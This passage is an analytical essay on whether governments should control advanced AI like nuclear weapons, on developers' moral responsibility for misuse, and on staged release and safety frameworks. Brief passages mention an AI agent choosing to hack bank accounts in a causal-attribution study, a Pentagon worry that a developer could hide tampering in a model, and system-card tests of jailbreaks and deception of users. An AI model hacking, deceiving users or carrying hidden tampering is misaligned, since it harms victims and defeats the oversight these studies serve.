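In his Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith agrees with Thompson and adds a reason from political theory. Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly on force, because if a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why private citizens may not own nuclear bombs. Although someone with a single bomb could not defeat the US military, the military could not stop that person from destroying a city.

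Leaders of AI companies expect their models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Smith concludes that a company demanding full control over such a model is in effect demanding the right to possess nuclear weapons. If Anthropic alone built a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and it remained obedient, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies did so, their chief executives would be warlords.

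Smith treats refusing to supply a capability as equivalent to possessing and using it. Anthropic did not ask to use force, or to stop the Department from buying other companies' models. A manufacturer that declines to sell ammunition to the army does not threaten the state's monopoly on force. That monopoly also does not require the state to make its own weapons. Lockheed Martin builds the missiles that American submarines carry, and private contractors run the laboratories that design nuclear warheads, under strict government control. Smith says AI companies must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, but submitting could mean obeying strict security laws while remaining free to turn down a contract.

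Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, bases the case for state control on democracy. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also doubts that anyone could write clear limits. If a company allowed autonomous systems only for defence, for example, it would have to say whether that includes protecting a unit during an attack, and whoever interprets the contract would be making military policy.

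Luckey is right that vague terms give power to whoever interprets them, but this is also true of the government's preferred term, "lawful". A law let the National Security Agency collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and after 2001 the agency interpreted this as permission to collect records of nearly every phone call in America. A contract that allows all lawful uses lets the government make such interpretations, sometimes in secret. Luckey's argument is more convincing when Congress has openly debated a practice and courts can review it. Anduril sells weapons to the Department, so Luckey has a commercial interest in how the Department treats its suppliers, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

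Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government control of advanced AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, two years before the dispute. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up was unfit to develop such a technology at all, so his objection would apply even to a company that set no limits on military use in its contracts.

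### Patel's and Ball's replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers Thompson and Aschenbrenner in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He accepts part of the government's case, and says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms. He imagines Elon Musk offering the Starlink satellite network to the military while reserving the right to cancel if it fought a war that Congress had not authorised. An army cannot let a supplier switch off something its operations depend on, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. But Patel objects to the government then threatening Anthropic's whole business.

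Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, so the Starlink example overstates its power. It could still have declined to supply the next model. Because models improve quickly, that refusal would matter more each year, but the Department would have time to change suppliers.

Patel responds to the nuclear comparison mainly by arguing that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb. A nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of uses throughout the economy. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons and nuclear bombs, but free societies restricted particular weapons and uses rather than giving the state command of every factory. Patel wants the same for AI, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

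He also points out that several companies can supply advanced AI. If the Department could sign a contract with one of Anthropic's half-dozen competitors, it had little reason to override Anthropic's property rights. Hegseth had made a similar point in February, when he told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors.

Finally, Patel doubts that the government would be a safer steward. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but thinks nobody is qualified to manage it. A regulator could call a model a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance, or call it deceptive because it criticised the administration's tariffs. The California ruling supports this worry, because Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. However, private owners can also abuse their power, and elections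 and courts restrain them less than they restrain a government.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objects on property-rights grounds. In "Clawed", an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* that Noahpinion quotes at length, he agrees that private companies probably shouldn't set military policy. But he argues that two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms, and that the government could have cancelled the contract if it came to regret them. In his view, by threatening to ruin the company instead, the government told every business that officials could take whatever they wanted in the name of national security.

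Anthropic's lawyers have made similar arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that one of them said at a hearing in May that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that other companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Smith answers Ball that the survival of the state's monopoly on force matters more than property. But Anthropic couldn't stop the government from cancelling its contracts in February, and Smith's answer would be serious only if the company could overpower the government.

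### If one company were far ahead

These replies are all easier to accept while several companies make comparable models than they would be if one company had systems that could outplan any government and break into almost any network, and no rival was likely to catch up for years.

Patel admits that his point about rival suppliers would not apply if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use its lead to take over the world. He says that organisation could not be a private company. He disagrees with Thompson mainly because he expects many companies to stay competitive. That expectation fit 2026 reasonably well, since OpenAI released a model that matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It could become wrong if AI sped up research enough for a small lead to grow.

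Smith thinks competition would not solve the problem, because several companies might each become stronger than the state. Competition can help a government buy what it needs without ensuring that it can enforce its laws. Still, competing companies could restrain one another, and a government could use one company's models to defend itself against another's. Smith's scenario of corporate warlords would therefore require the companies to outgrow the state together.

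If one company had an overwhelming lead in AI, the comparison with industrialisation would still be accurate but less reassuring. AI would still have thousands of civilian uses, but a ban on destructive uses works only if the government can enforce it. Thousands of factory owners had to obey the law during industrialisation because none of them could defeat the police. A company with such a lead might be powerful enough to disobey it.

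Patel's doubts about the government would become more serious if it took over the leading company, because the people who already command the army and the police would also control the most powerful AI. His concession rules out private control, but his argument also gives little reason to trust the government with it. The best solution is probably to divide control. Congress could set the rules for use, courts could review them, and independent inspectors could check both the company and the agencies using its models. This would be slower than military command, which would be a real disadvantage in an emergency.

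Ball's objection would still matter, but it would apply to how the government took control. American law already lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Congress debated who should control atomic energy before it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put bomb material under public ownership and gave a civilian commission charge of it. A similar law for AI could respect property rights in a way that Hegseth's three-day deadline did not.

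### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

A government that decided to control AI like nuclear weapons would also need methods that work. State controls on nuclear weapons depend on physical facts about the weapons, and many of those facts have no equivalent in AI.

**Scarce materials.** The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon comes from large, specialised plants, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can concentrate on accounting for those materials. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make these chips, and training a leading model takes a great many. But businesses also use them for ordinary work, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so governments can't account for chips as strictly as for plutonium. They can still monitor the largest data centres, as long as they keep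 revising the computing threshold that triggers a check.

Model weights, unlike warheads, are easy to copy. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing warhead, and the thief can make as many further copies as storage allows. Arms-control treaties that count and destroy warheads therefore have no direct counterpart for models, because no government could prove that it had deleted every copy, and any that survived could be copied again. States could still limit how many copies run at once, because running them takes chips, and they could require developers to protect the weights from theft.

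AI development is harder to monitor from outside than nuclear weapons development. Satellites can spot reactors and many enrichment plants, uranium leaves detectable traces, and a worldwide network of sensors picks up nuclear tests. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but their images can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors for an AI treaty would therefore need access to the chips, records or models, which companies and governments would hesitate to give because it could expose their secrets.

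Even with access to a model, inspectors may not be able to verify that it is safe. The Pentagon had Claude on its own systems and could test every version before using it, yet it still argued that a hostile developer might have hidden something in the model. Lin found that the government had not explained why testing would miss such tampering. If the Pentagon's worry was sincere, a foreign inspector with less access would have even more reason to doubt the test results.

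Nuclear bombs have almost no civilian use, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could offer countries a bargain: most gave up the bomb, and all could share in peaceful nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs share some ingredients but are different objects. A general language model can help a hospital and an attacker with the same weights, so governments can't ban the dangerous object and share the useful one. A country could therefore impose a general ban on possession only if it were willing to give up the benefits too. State ownership would also be much more disruptive than it is for nuclear weapons, because the state would be taking over a technology that businesses throughout the economy depend on. Restricting particular uses or abilities would avoid some of that disruption.

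A nuclear test gives fairly clear proof that a state has the bomb, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. The line between having the bomb and not having it is not always clear, since Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal and some countries could build a bomb quickly if they chose to. The line is much less clear for AI, because models gain different abilities gradually. Smith says governments will try to take control once AI is likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and Thompson makes his conclusion depend on "the extent that" AI equals nuclear weapons. Neither gives a test for when AI has reached that point. A treaty or law on AI could not rely on one unmistakable event, so it would have to use capability thresholds that regulators revised as models and tests improved.

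Nine states have nuclear weapons, and other governments can threaten or negotiate with each of them. By contrast, several American and Chinese companies have very capable AI models, and anyone can download some of the Chinese ones. Taking over Anthropic would give the US government no control over those downloads. Threatening retaliation is also a less reliable deterrent when an attacker could be a small group using an anonymous copy. Yet there are few nuclear powers partly because of policy. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. The number of organisations with the most dangerous AI models could likewise depend on what governments do before those models spread.

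A leading model most resembles a nuclear weapon while it exists only in its developer's data centres. Then it depends on scarce chips, few people hold the weights, and a government knows whom to inspect. Once the weights are public, hardly any of the methods used to control nuclear weapons work. State control would therefore have to begin early, when officials know least about what a model can do. This makes independent testing before release more important than one would expect from the nuclear comparison.

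### What the comparison asks of developers

If advanced AI is a weapon, its makers might seem to have the responsibilities of arms manufacturers. Those companies must protect their designs from spies, meet the customer's specifications and get permission to sell abroad, but they don't normally decide how a state uses what they have sold. The comparison can therefore add to AI developers' duties while reducing their say over how their models are used. The US government claimed both kinds of authority over Anthropic in 2026, when it demanded Claude for all lawful military uses in February and restricted two of the company's models under export rules in June.

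Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons fits the role of an arms maker fairly well. An aircraft engine maker is expected to tell the air force when the engine will fail, and Amodei was giving a similar warning about Claude. The Department could reasonably ask to test the claim itself. If it used Claude in such weapons after a clear warning, it would then bear much of the responsibility for a failure.

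The refusal to support mass surveillance goes further than a warning about the product. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but Amodei also thought such surveillance would be wrong even where it was legal. Thompson and Luckey have a good argument that elected lawmakers should settle that question for the country. That doesn't mean a company must take part before they do. Engineers and companies can ordinarily refuse work they think is wrong, and the government can look for someone else.

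Under the public-safety argument, developers should watch for misuse and cut off dangerous customers, while under the state-control argument, they should not restrict the government. These demands don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different customers. But a government can do more harm with AI than almost any private user, and Anthropic could not see what the Department did with Claude. A developer that has no say over a use and no way to learn about it can't fairly be held fully responsible for the result. It would still be responsible for choosing to supply the model and for disclosing the flaws it knew about.

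How much a refusal achieves is a separate question. Patel estimates the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one image every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that a model processes) per image, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. One camera would produce about 3.15 million images a year and cost about $315 to watch, so watching all of them would cost roughly $30 billion a year. If the price fell tenfold each year, the annual cost would fall to about $300 million after two years.

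The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the video and acting on what the AI found, but it shows why Patel expects mass surveillance to become affordable even if every leading developer refuses to help. He predicts that within about a year many others will be able to build models as good as today's best, and that one of them will be willing to sell. Patel still admires Anthropic's refusal because it may help establish that Americans don't accept such surveillance. Only a law could stop the government from turning to another supplier or running an open-weight model itself.

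## Developers' moral responsibility for what others do with their models

Unlike the Pentagon, most people who might do harm with a model don't tell its developer what they want it for. If one of them uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, that person is to blame, but many people would say that the developer is responsible too. They could mean that the developer deserves some of the blame, had a duty to prevent the attack, or should pay for the damage.

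### Blame, prevention and payment

Blame concerns harm that has already happened, while a duty of prevention concerns the future and often comes with a particular job. The philosopher John Forge, in *Responsible Dual Use* (2013), gives the example of a railway guard who has to make sure the doors are closed before the train leaves. A passenger who notices an open door ought to help, but only the guard has a special responsibility for the doors. An obligation to pay for harm can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

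A duty to prevent harm, blame for harm and an obligation to pay for it can each exist without the other two. A train guard has a duty to check the doors even if no passenger has ever been hurt and there is nothing to blame anyone for. A guard who left a door open, so that a passenger fell out, is still to blame after retiring, even though someone else now checks the doors and the railway company has compensated the passenger. If the company was insured, the insurer ultimately bore the cost, although it didn't leave the door open and had no duty to close it.

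A company that carelessly published a language model's weights two years ago may be to blame for an attack that uses the model today, even if the company can no longer prevent it. A company that runs a model on its own machines has a duty to watch for misuse before any has occurred. A government could also make every developer pay into a fund for victims without finding any developer at fault.

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a volcano can cause deaths without being morally responsible for them, and says the same of robots controlled by AI. On this view, if an AI agent does something terrible, any blame has to fall on the people who built, supplied or used it.

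### The argument for developer responsibility

The case for holding developers responsible has five premises:

1. A developer knowingly creates an ability that people can use to do serious harm.
2. It can foresee that some people will use it that way.
3. It can reduce the misuse at reasonable cost.
4. It profits from supplying the model.
5. Anyone who knowingly supplies the means to do serious harm, and can reduce that harm at reasonable cost, has a duty to do so and is partly to blame for what happens otherwise.

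The conclusion is that developers must try to reduce misuse, share the blame if they neglect this, and should help pay for the harm.

The premise that developers profit from their models supports only the claim that they should pay for the resulting harm. It seems unfair for a company to keep the income from a risky activity while strangers bear the losses. But a charity that gave away a dangerous model would have the same duty to be careful as a company that sold it.

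The last premise is a moral principle that philosophers have defended in several versions. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), argues that it is wrong to knowingly give people the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. Seumas Miller, in *Moral Responsibility, Collective-Action Problems and the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2013), defends a narrower rule that covers only the means to do great harm, and only when the recipients will do great harm if they get the chance. Neither rule is absolute; Miller, for example, thinks it is usually fine to give guns to the police. A model that helps swindlers write letters would need a justification under Forge's rule but probably not under Miller's. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would need one under both.

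Suzanne Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013), explains why a supplier has a stronger duty than a bystander. She holds that people are accountable for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and they provided the means or the opportunity. One of her examples is a bartender whose customer drives home drunk. Anyone who sees the customer pick up the car keys has a reason to step in, but the bartender has a stronger reason because they served the drinks.

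### The attacker's free choice

One objection to holding developers responsible is that the attacker freely chose to do harm and the developer didn't. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that people looking for the cause of a harm tend to pick a free and deliberate human act over other contributing events.

Miller replies that another person's choice may reduce a supplier's responsibility without removing it. This is convincing when the supplier had good reason to expect the choice. Serving a drunk customer is dangerous because the customer may choose to drive, so the bartender should expect that possibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American tort law takes a similar view of harm that falls within the risk someone created.

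Ordinary people also seem willing to see others besides the user as causes of harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which a user and an AI system stole money from bank accounts by hacking. Participants rated how much each had caused the loss, from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 on average and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack, the user scored 51 and the AI 80. In a version that added the developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and gave the user a lower score than before.

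These ratings show people's beliefs about responsibility, which can be wrong. Still, the ratings suggest that the objection from free choice will persuade fewer people as AI agents make more of the decisions. The lower score for the user is harder to defend, because a company's carelessness does not make a robber who ordered the hacking any less guilty.

### Many contributors

Several parties usually handle a model before it does harm, so each can blame another. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how responsibility for an agent that breaks into computers is spread across the company that trained the model, the people who built the agent around it, and the users who run it. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026) makes a similar point about research, where scientists, funders and governments can each act at some stage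 but none has full control.

Miller answers that blame doesn't have to shrink when people share it. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him.

However, the stabbers all attacked the victim, while a developer normally doesn't want the attack to happen. Developers fit better into another of Miller's categories, people who share responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions. A developer in this position is guilty of carelessness, and perhaps so is the firm that turned the model into an agent without checking its customers, but neither is guilty of the attack itself.

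Miller also accepts that some contributions are too small to matter much, citing the many scientists who worked on the human genome project. He thinks responsibility can disappear when a harm is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people. An engineer who made a training program run slightly faster therefore bears little responsibility, much less than an executive who released a model after tests showed that it could help with a biological attack.

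Some scientists believe they may make their decisions without morally judging how people are likely to use the results. Douglas (2014) calls this view "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. It could be a sensible division of labour if somebody else were judging those uses well. But it is a poor excuse for an AI developer, which usually knows far more about an unreleased model than any official does.

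### "Someone else would have built it"

Developers often say that if they had not built a dangerous model, a competitor would have. This can be a good reason to think that holding back would achieve little, especially if people can already download an equally capable model. It is a weaker defence against blame, since a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver ready.

The prediction may also be wrong. Leo Szilard pushed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one first. Forge recounts that by the time the Americans had nearly finished theirs, it was clear that Germany would not beat them to it. Szilard and others then proposed demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them and used it on Japanese cities. Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew, but he had helped start a project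 that he could not stop when the reason for it disappeared.

Miller treats this as a collective action problem. A company may judge that a project is too dangerous for humanity and go ahead anyway because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. If every company reasons like this, they all do something that each would have preferred nobody to do. That is a good argument for rules that bind all of them, but it doesn't excuse a company that opposes such rules and then complains that it has no choice.

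The objection that a rival would have built the same model is about whether to build it. A developer that is sure of this can still decide how carefully to supply its own model.

### Benefits that outweigh the harm

Another defence is that a model does more good than harm. Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), shows how to test such a claim. In a simplified example, a scientist is considering research on a flu virus. The research has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives saved, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 lives lost. The project is therefore expected to do more harm than good, although the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

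Suppose the scientist could cut the chance of an attack to 1% by keeping part of the method secret. The expected harm would fall to 1,000 deaths, and the project would save 1,500 lives on balance. The benefits would then justify doing the research with the precaution but not without it. Even if the project had been worthwhile without the precaution, refusing one with so little downside would still have raised the expected number of deaths. In the same way, the benefits of a language model can justify releasing it without justifying leaving out a filter that would prevent serious harm with little downside.

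Douglas discusses several objections to this method. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and some people think it reasonable to avoid a small chance of disaster even when the average result looks good. Others would give less weight to harm that a scientist foresees but doesn't intend, or that someone else inflicts. These objections support different conclusions, so they don't clearly favour developers.

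Forge sets a much stricter standard. He argues that only uses that prevent harm can justify research with a harmful use, because morality requires people to avoid harming others but only encourages them to do good. By this standard, a model's help with medical research or software repair would count in its favour, but the time it saves an advertising agency would not.

This seems too strict for a general technology. Trains and electricity kill some people every year, and much of what they provide is convenience. A richer society can also afford better hospitals, which makes it hard to separate convenience from preventing harm. But Forge is right that the people who benefit from a risky technology are often not the ones who suffer from it. A company's profits and its customers' saved time are weak reasons to expose strangers to the risk of an epidemic.

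### Misuse that the developer could not predict

Few developers could have predicted that fighters in Nigeria would ask a model how to get motorcycles across an obstacle. A developer can't be blamed for failing to foresee every such case. According to *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down*, a study of biofuels, this is a general problem for attempts to make innovators responsible, because people usually tie responsibility to foreseeable consequences and innovators can foresee few of them.

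But foreseeing a kind of harm doesn't require foreseeing each instance. The bartender in Uniacke's example doesn't know which customer will drive home drunk, but can be almost certain that one eventually will. Developers similarly know that some customers will use their models for fraud and malicious software because, as Happe and colleagues note, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on how people have abused their models.

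Forge accepts that Newton could not have known all the uses of his theory of gravity. He thinks modern scientists have less of an excuse, since they often have to list a project's possible benefits when they apply for funding and could consider the possible harms at the same time. AI companies also make confident predictions about the good their models will do. A company that expects its model to speed up drug discovery can't plausibly say it never considered that the same ability could help someone make poison.

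Some models will still behave in ways that nobody expected. Miller argues that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons doesn't leave a gap in moral responsibility. Commanders who know that a weapon is unpredictable and use it anyway are responsible for the results, and designers and manufacturers who knew share that responsibility. Uncertainty about a model is therefore a reason for its developer to be cautious before release. After release, developers could follow the approach that *Gone with the Wind* suggests for contamination from genetically modified crops. Owners who can't predict where their crops will spread can make them easier to trace, learn how they spread, and use that knowledge to limit the contamination. A developer that fails to foresee a new kind of misuse may have done nothing wrong, but it has less excuse if it misses the same kind again.

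### Weapons by design and weapons by use

The argument so far assumes that the developer would prefer nobody to do harm with its model, but some models are designed as weapons, such as an agent that a company trains to disable an enemy's power stations. Miller doesn't count guns as dual-use technology, because harm is their primary use. The developer of a model designed as a weapon can't call an attack misuse merely because it caused damage. It has to justify the damage, and whether it can do so depends on who will use the weapon, against whom, and for what purpose.

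Forge thinks designing weapons is almost impossible to justify. The usual justification is that a country needs them for defence. He replies that no weapon is inherently defensive. A system that shoots down missiles can protect a country from a surprise attack, but it can also protect an aggressor from retaliation.

A design also outlasts the emergency that led to it. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union, and sixty years later he was distressed that people were using it to kill civilians. Most of the rifles from 1946 have rusted, but anyone with the right skills and materials can make new ones. The problem is worse with model weights, because copying them takes no skill in making weapons.

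In 2007 Forge still allowed weapons research during an immediate threat, but in *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014) he concluded that defence and deterrence never justify it. That goes too far, because designing weapons can take years, so a country with a hostile neighbour may have to start before an invasion is close. And if only peaceful countries gave up weapons research, aggressors would gain. But Forge's argument about designs is a good reason for the makers of an AI weapon to plan for what will happen to the weights after the war.

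The developer of a model that can be used as a weapon, but wasn't built as one, has less to justify than a weapon's maker. It has to defend the risk it took and the precautions it chose, but not the attack, which it never wanted. Calling every advanced model a weapon hides this difference. It implies that ordinary developers intended the harm, and it lets the maker of a real weapon claim that its product is no worse than a chatbot. A company that retrains a general model to select military targets has made a weapon. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, stresses that companies make the design choices that shape such systems long before any army deploys them.

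### The locksmith, the chemist and the gunsmith

A locksmith who teaches evening classes gives students a skill that burglars can use. Most students want to get into their own homes or learn the trade, and a burglar can do only limited harm at a time and could often just break a window instead. The locksmith is not to blame if one student out of hundreds turns to burglary. That would change if the student had asked how to open the door of a particular neighbour who was away on holiday. Happe and colleagues cite two studies on teaching computer security, which conclude that students have to learn attacks to become good defenders, but that schools should supervise them and set codes of conduct. A model that explains how locks or networks work in general is like the locksmith's class.

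A chemist who publishes a way to make a substance can't choose who reads it or take the information back. If the substance is a cheap medicine that could at worst make someone ill, the chemist should publish. But if the method would let a small group kill thousands of people, one malicious reader is enough to cause a disaster, however many of the others are honest. The chemist still has options between full publication and silence. Douglas mentions publishing only part of the work or restricting who receives it, and Forge would share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in the same position, except that people who obtain the weights can also ask the model questions.

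A gunsmith who sells a gun to a stranger is selling something made to injure, so the buyer's intentions matter from the start. The gunsmith can meet the buyer, ask questions and refuse the sale. If a customer seems calm and honest after a reasonable check but later commits a murder, the gunsmith deserves little or no blame, but deserves a great deal if the customer was shouting threats against a former wife. In either case, the gunsmith can do little to prevent the murder once the customer leaves the shop.

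### A firm that keeps serving a misused model

Suppose a firm runs an agent that tests websites for flaws. The firm learns from its records that one customer has used the agent to break into dozens of companies that never agreed to a test. Before, it knew only that some customer might do this, but now it knows which one did and can close the account in minutes.

If the firm keeps serving the customer until September because the account is profitable, it is much more to blame than the gunsmith who made a reasonable check. The gunsmith lost control of the gun after one sale, but the firm gives new help each time the agent runs and watches how that help is used. Its care when the customer signed up doesn't excuse the later break-ins.

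Continuing control over a hosted model strengthens a developer's duty to prevent misuse, because the developer can learn things it didn't know at the time of the sale and act on them without having to recover anything from the customer. Prevention is therefore easier, and more likely to work, than it is for an object that has left the shop. The duty has limits. A developer would deserve little blame if a banned customer returned under a false name and got past careful checks. If many honest customers relied on the agent to test websites, requiring proof that they owned the sites would be better than shutting the service down.

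If developers were responsible only for harms they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) addresses a related problem, that conversations with an AI assistant can gradually harm the user, for example by making a lonely person dependent on it. A developer may be able to see such a pattern only by studying many users together. The paper argues that a developer that could detect the pattern and doesn't has failed in its duty of care, even if it could not have prevented the harm. This argument rests partly on the fact that developers encourage users to rely on them, which doesn't apply to strangers whom a user attacks. Those strangers have a different claim on the developer, because it supplies the means to hurt them and they never agreed to the risk.

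Looking for misuse can mean reading private conversations. A developer can reduce this intrusion by using automated checks and having people read only what the checks flag, but some innocent users will still lose privacy. The duty to look should therefore be strictest for the most dangerous abilities. It would be reasonable to watch closely for attempts to make biological weapons, but unreasonable to search everyone's messages for minor offences.

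A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor copies on other people's computers, but it still bears some responsibility for the foreseeable results of giving up that control. There can be good reasons to publish, such as letting defenders and researchers use the model without permission. However, the developer then has to take all its precautions against misuse before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

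In 2007 Forge suggested that scientists who design weapons in an emergency should keep the patents, license the designs only until the threat has passed, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted this might sound utopian. The approach is much more practical for a hosted model, because a developer that never hands over the weights can withdraw a dangerous ability from every customer on the same day.

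## What developers are expected to do before and after release

How much a developer can do about misuse depends on how it releases a model. The choice of release method became controversial in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than current chatbots.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. The full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

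During those nine months OpenAI and four outside research groups looked for signs of harm. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news articles written by GPT-2. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the next largest version's 6.72. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's writing. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions it had already published.

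The delay probably prevented little. The two master's students who rebuilt the full model had put their copy online in August, and no widespread misuse followed. But the delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions before OpenAI released the full model. It also showed that a developer could release a model gradually instead of publishing everything or nothing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

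When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had much firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI, which had been guessing how people might use GPT-2. Mythos Preview could already write working exploits for major operating systems and browsers. Some Reddit commenters still suspected marketing and brought up GPT-2, according to InfoQ (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reason that the software industry needed time to prepare.

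OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones, and everyone received each version at the same time and could keep it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview first and never handed over the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

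In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Giving such organisations priority is sensible when access is scarce, because a small hospital benefits when its software supplier repairs a flaw. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, and it had admitted about 200.

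The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but fixing them proved harder. The security firm VulnCheck later criticised how few of the flaws on Anthropic's public list had been fixed, according to *Infosecurity Magazine* (November 2026). Software is not much safer when its maintainers receive 50 new reports but no extra staff to fix the flaws.

Anthropic had acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It said it would shift its support towards those tasks, and many partners were using Mythos Preview to write the repairs. It also said no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. By September it was offering one model in two versions, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, declines the riskiest requests about cybersecurity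 and biology or passes them to other Claude models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

### From capability threshold to release decision

Developers now try to decide in advance when a model needs this kind of treatment by publishing safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities to precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

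A framework starts with capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find new flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, largely by itself. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished product and impatient customers has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is acceptable.

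The developer then tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including resistance to jailbreaks, obedience to restrictions, deception of users, and evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. No test measures a real attack, so someone has to judge whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold.

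Under OpenAI's framework, the safeguards a model needs depend on its capability level. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do damage from inside the company or after being stolen.

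At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the precautions are good enough. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, have the final say on whether to accept that advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI's Astra model went through these steps in late summer. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making it the first OpenAI model in that category. OpenAI published the system card two days later. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules.

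Anthropic's original policy said which safeguards each level of ability would require, but the company has moved away from fixed rules of this kind. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Its own duties centre on a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

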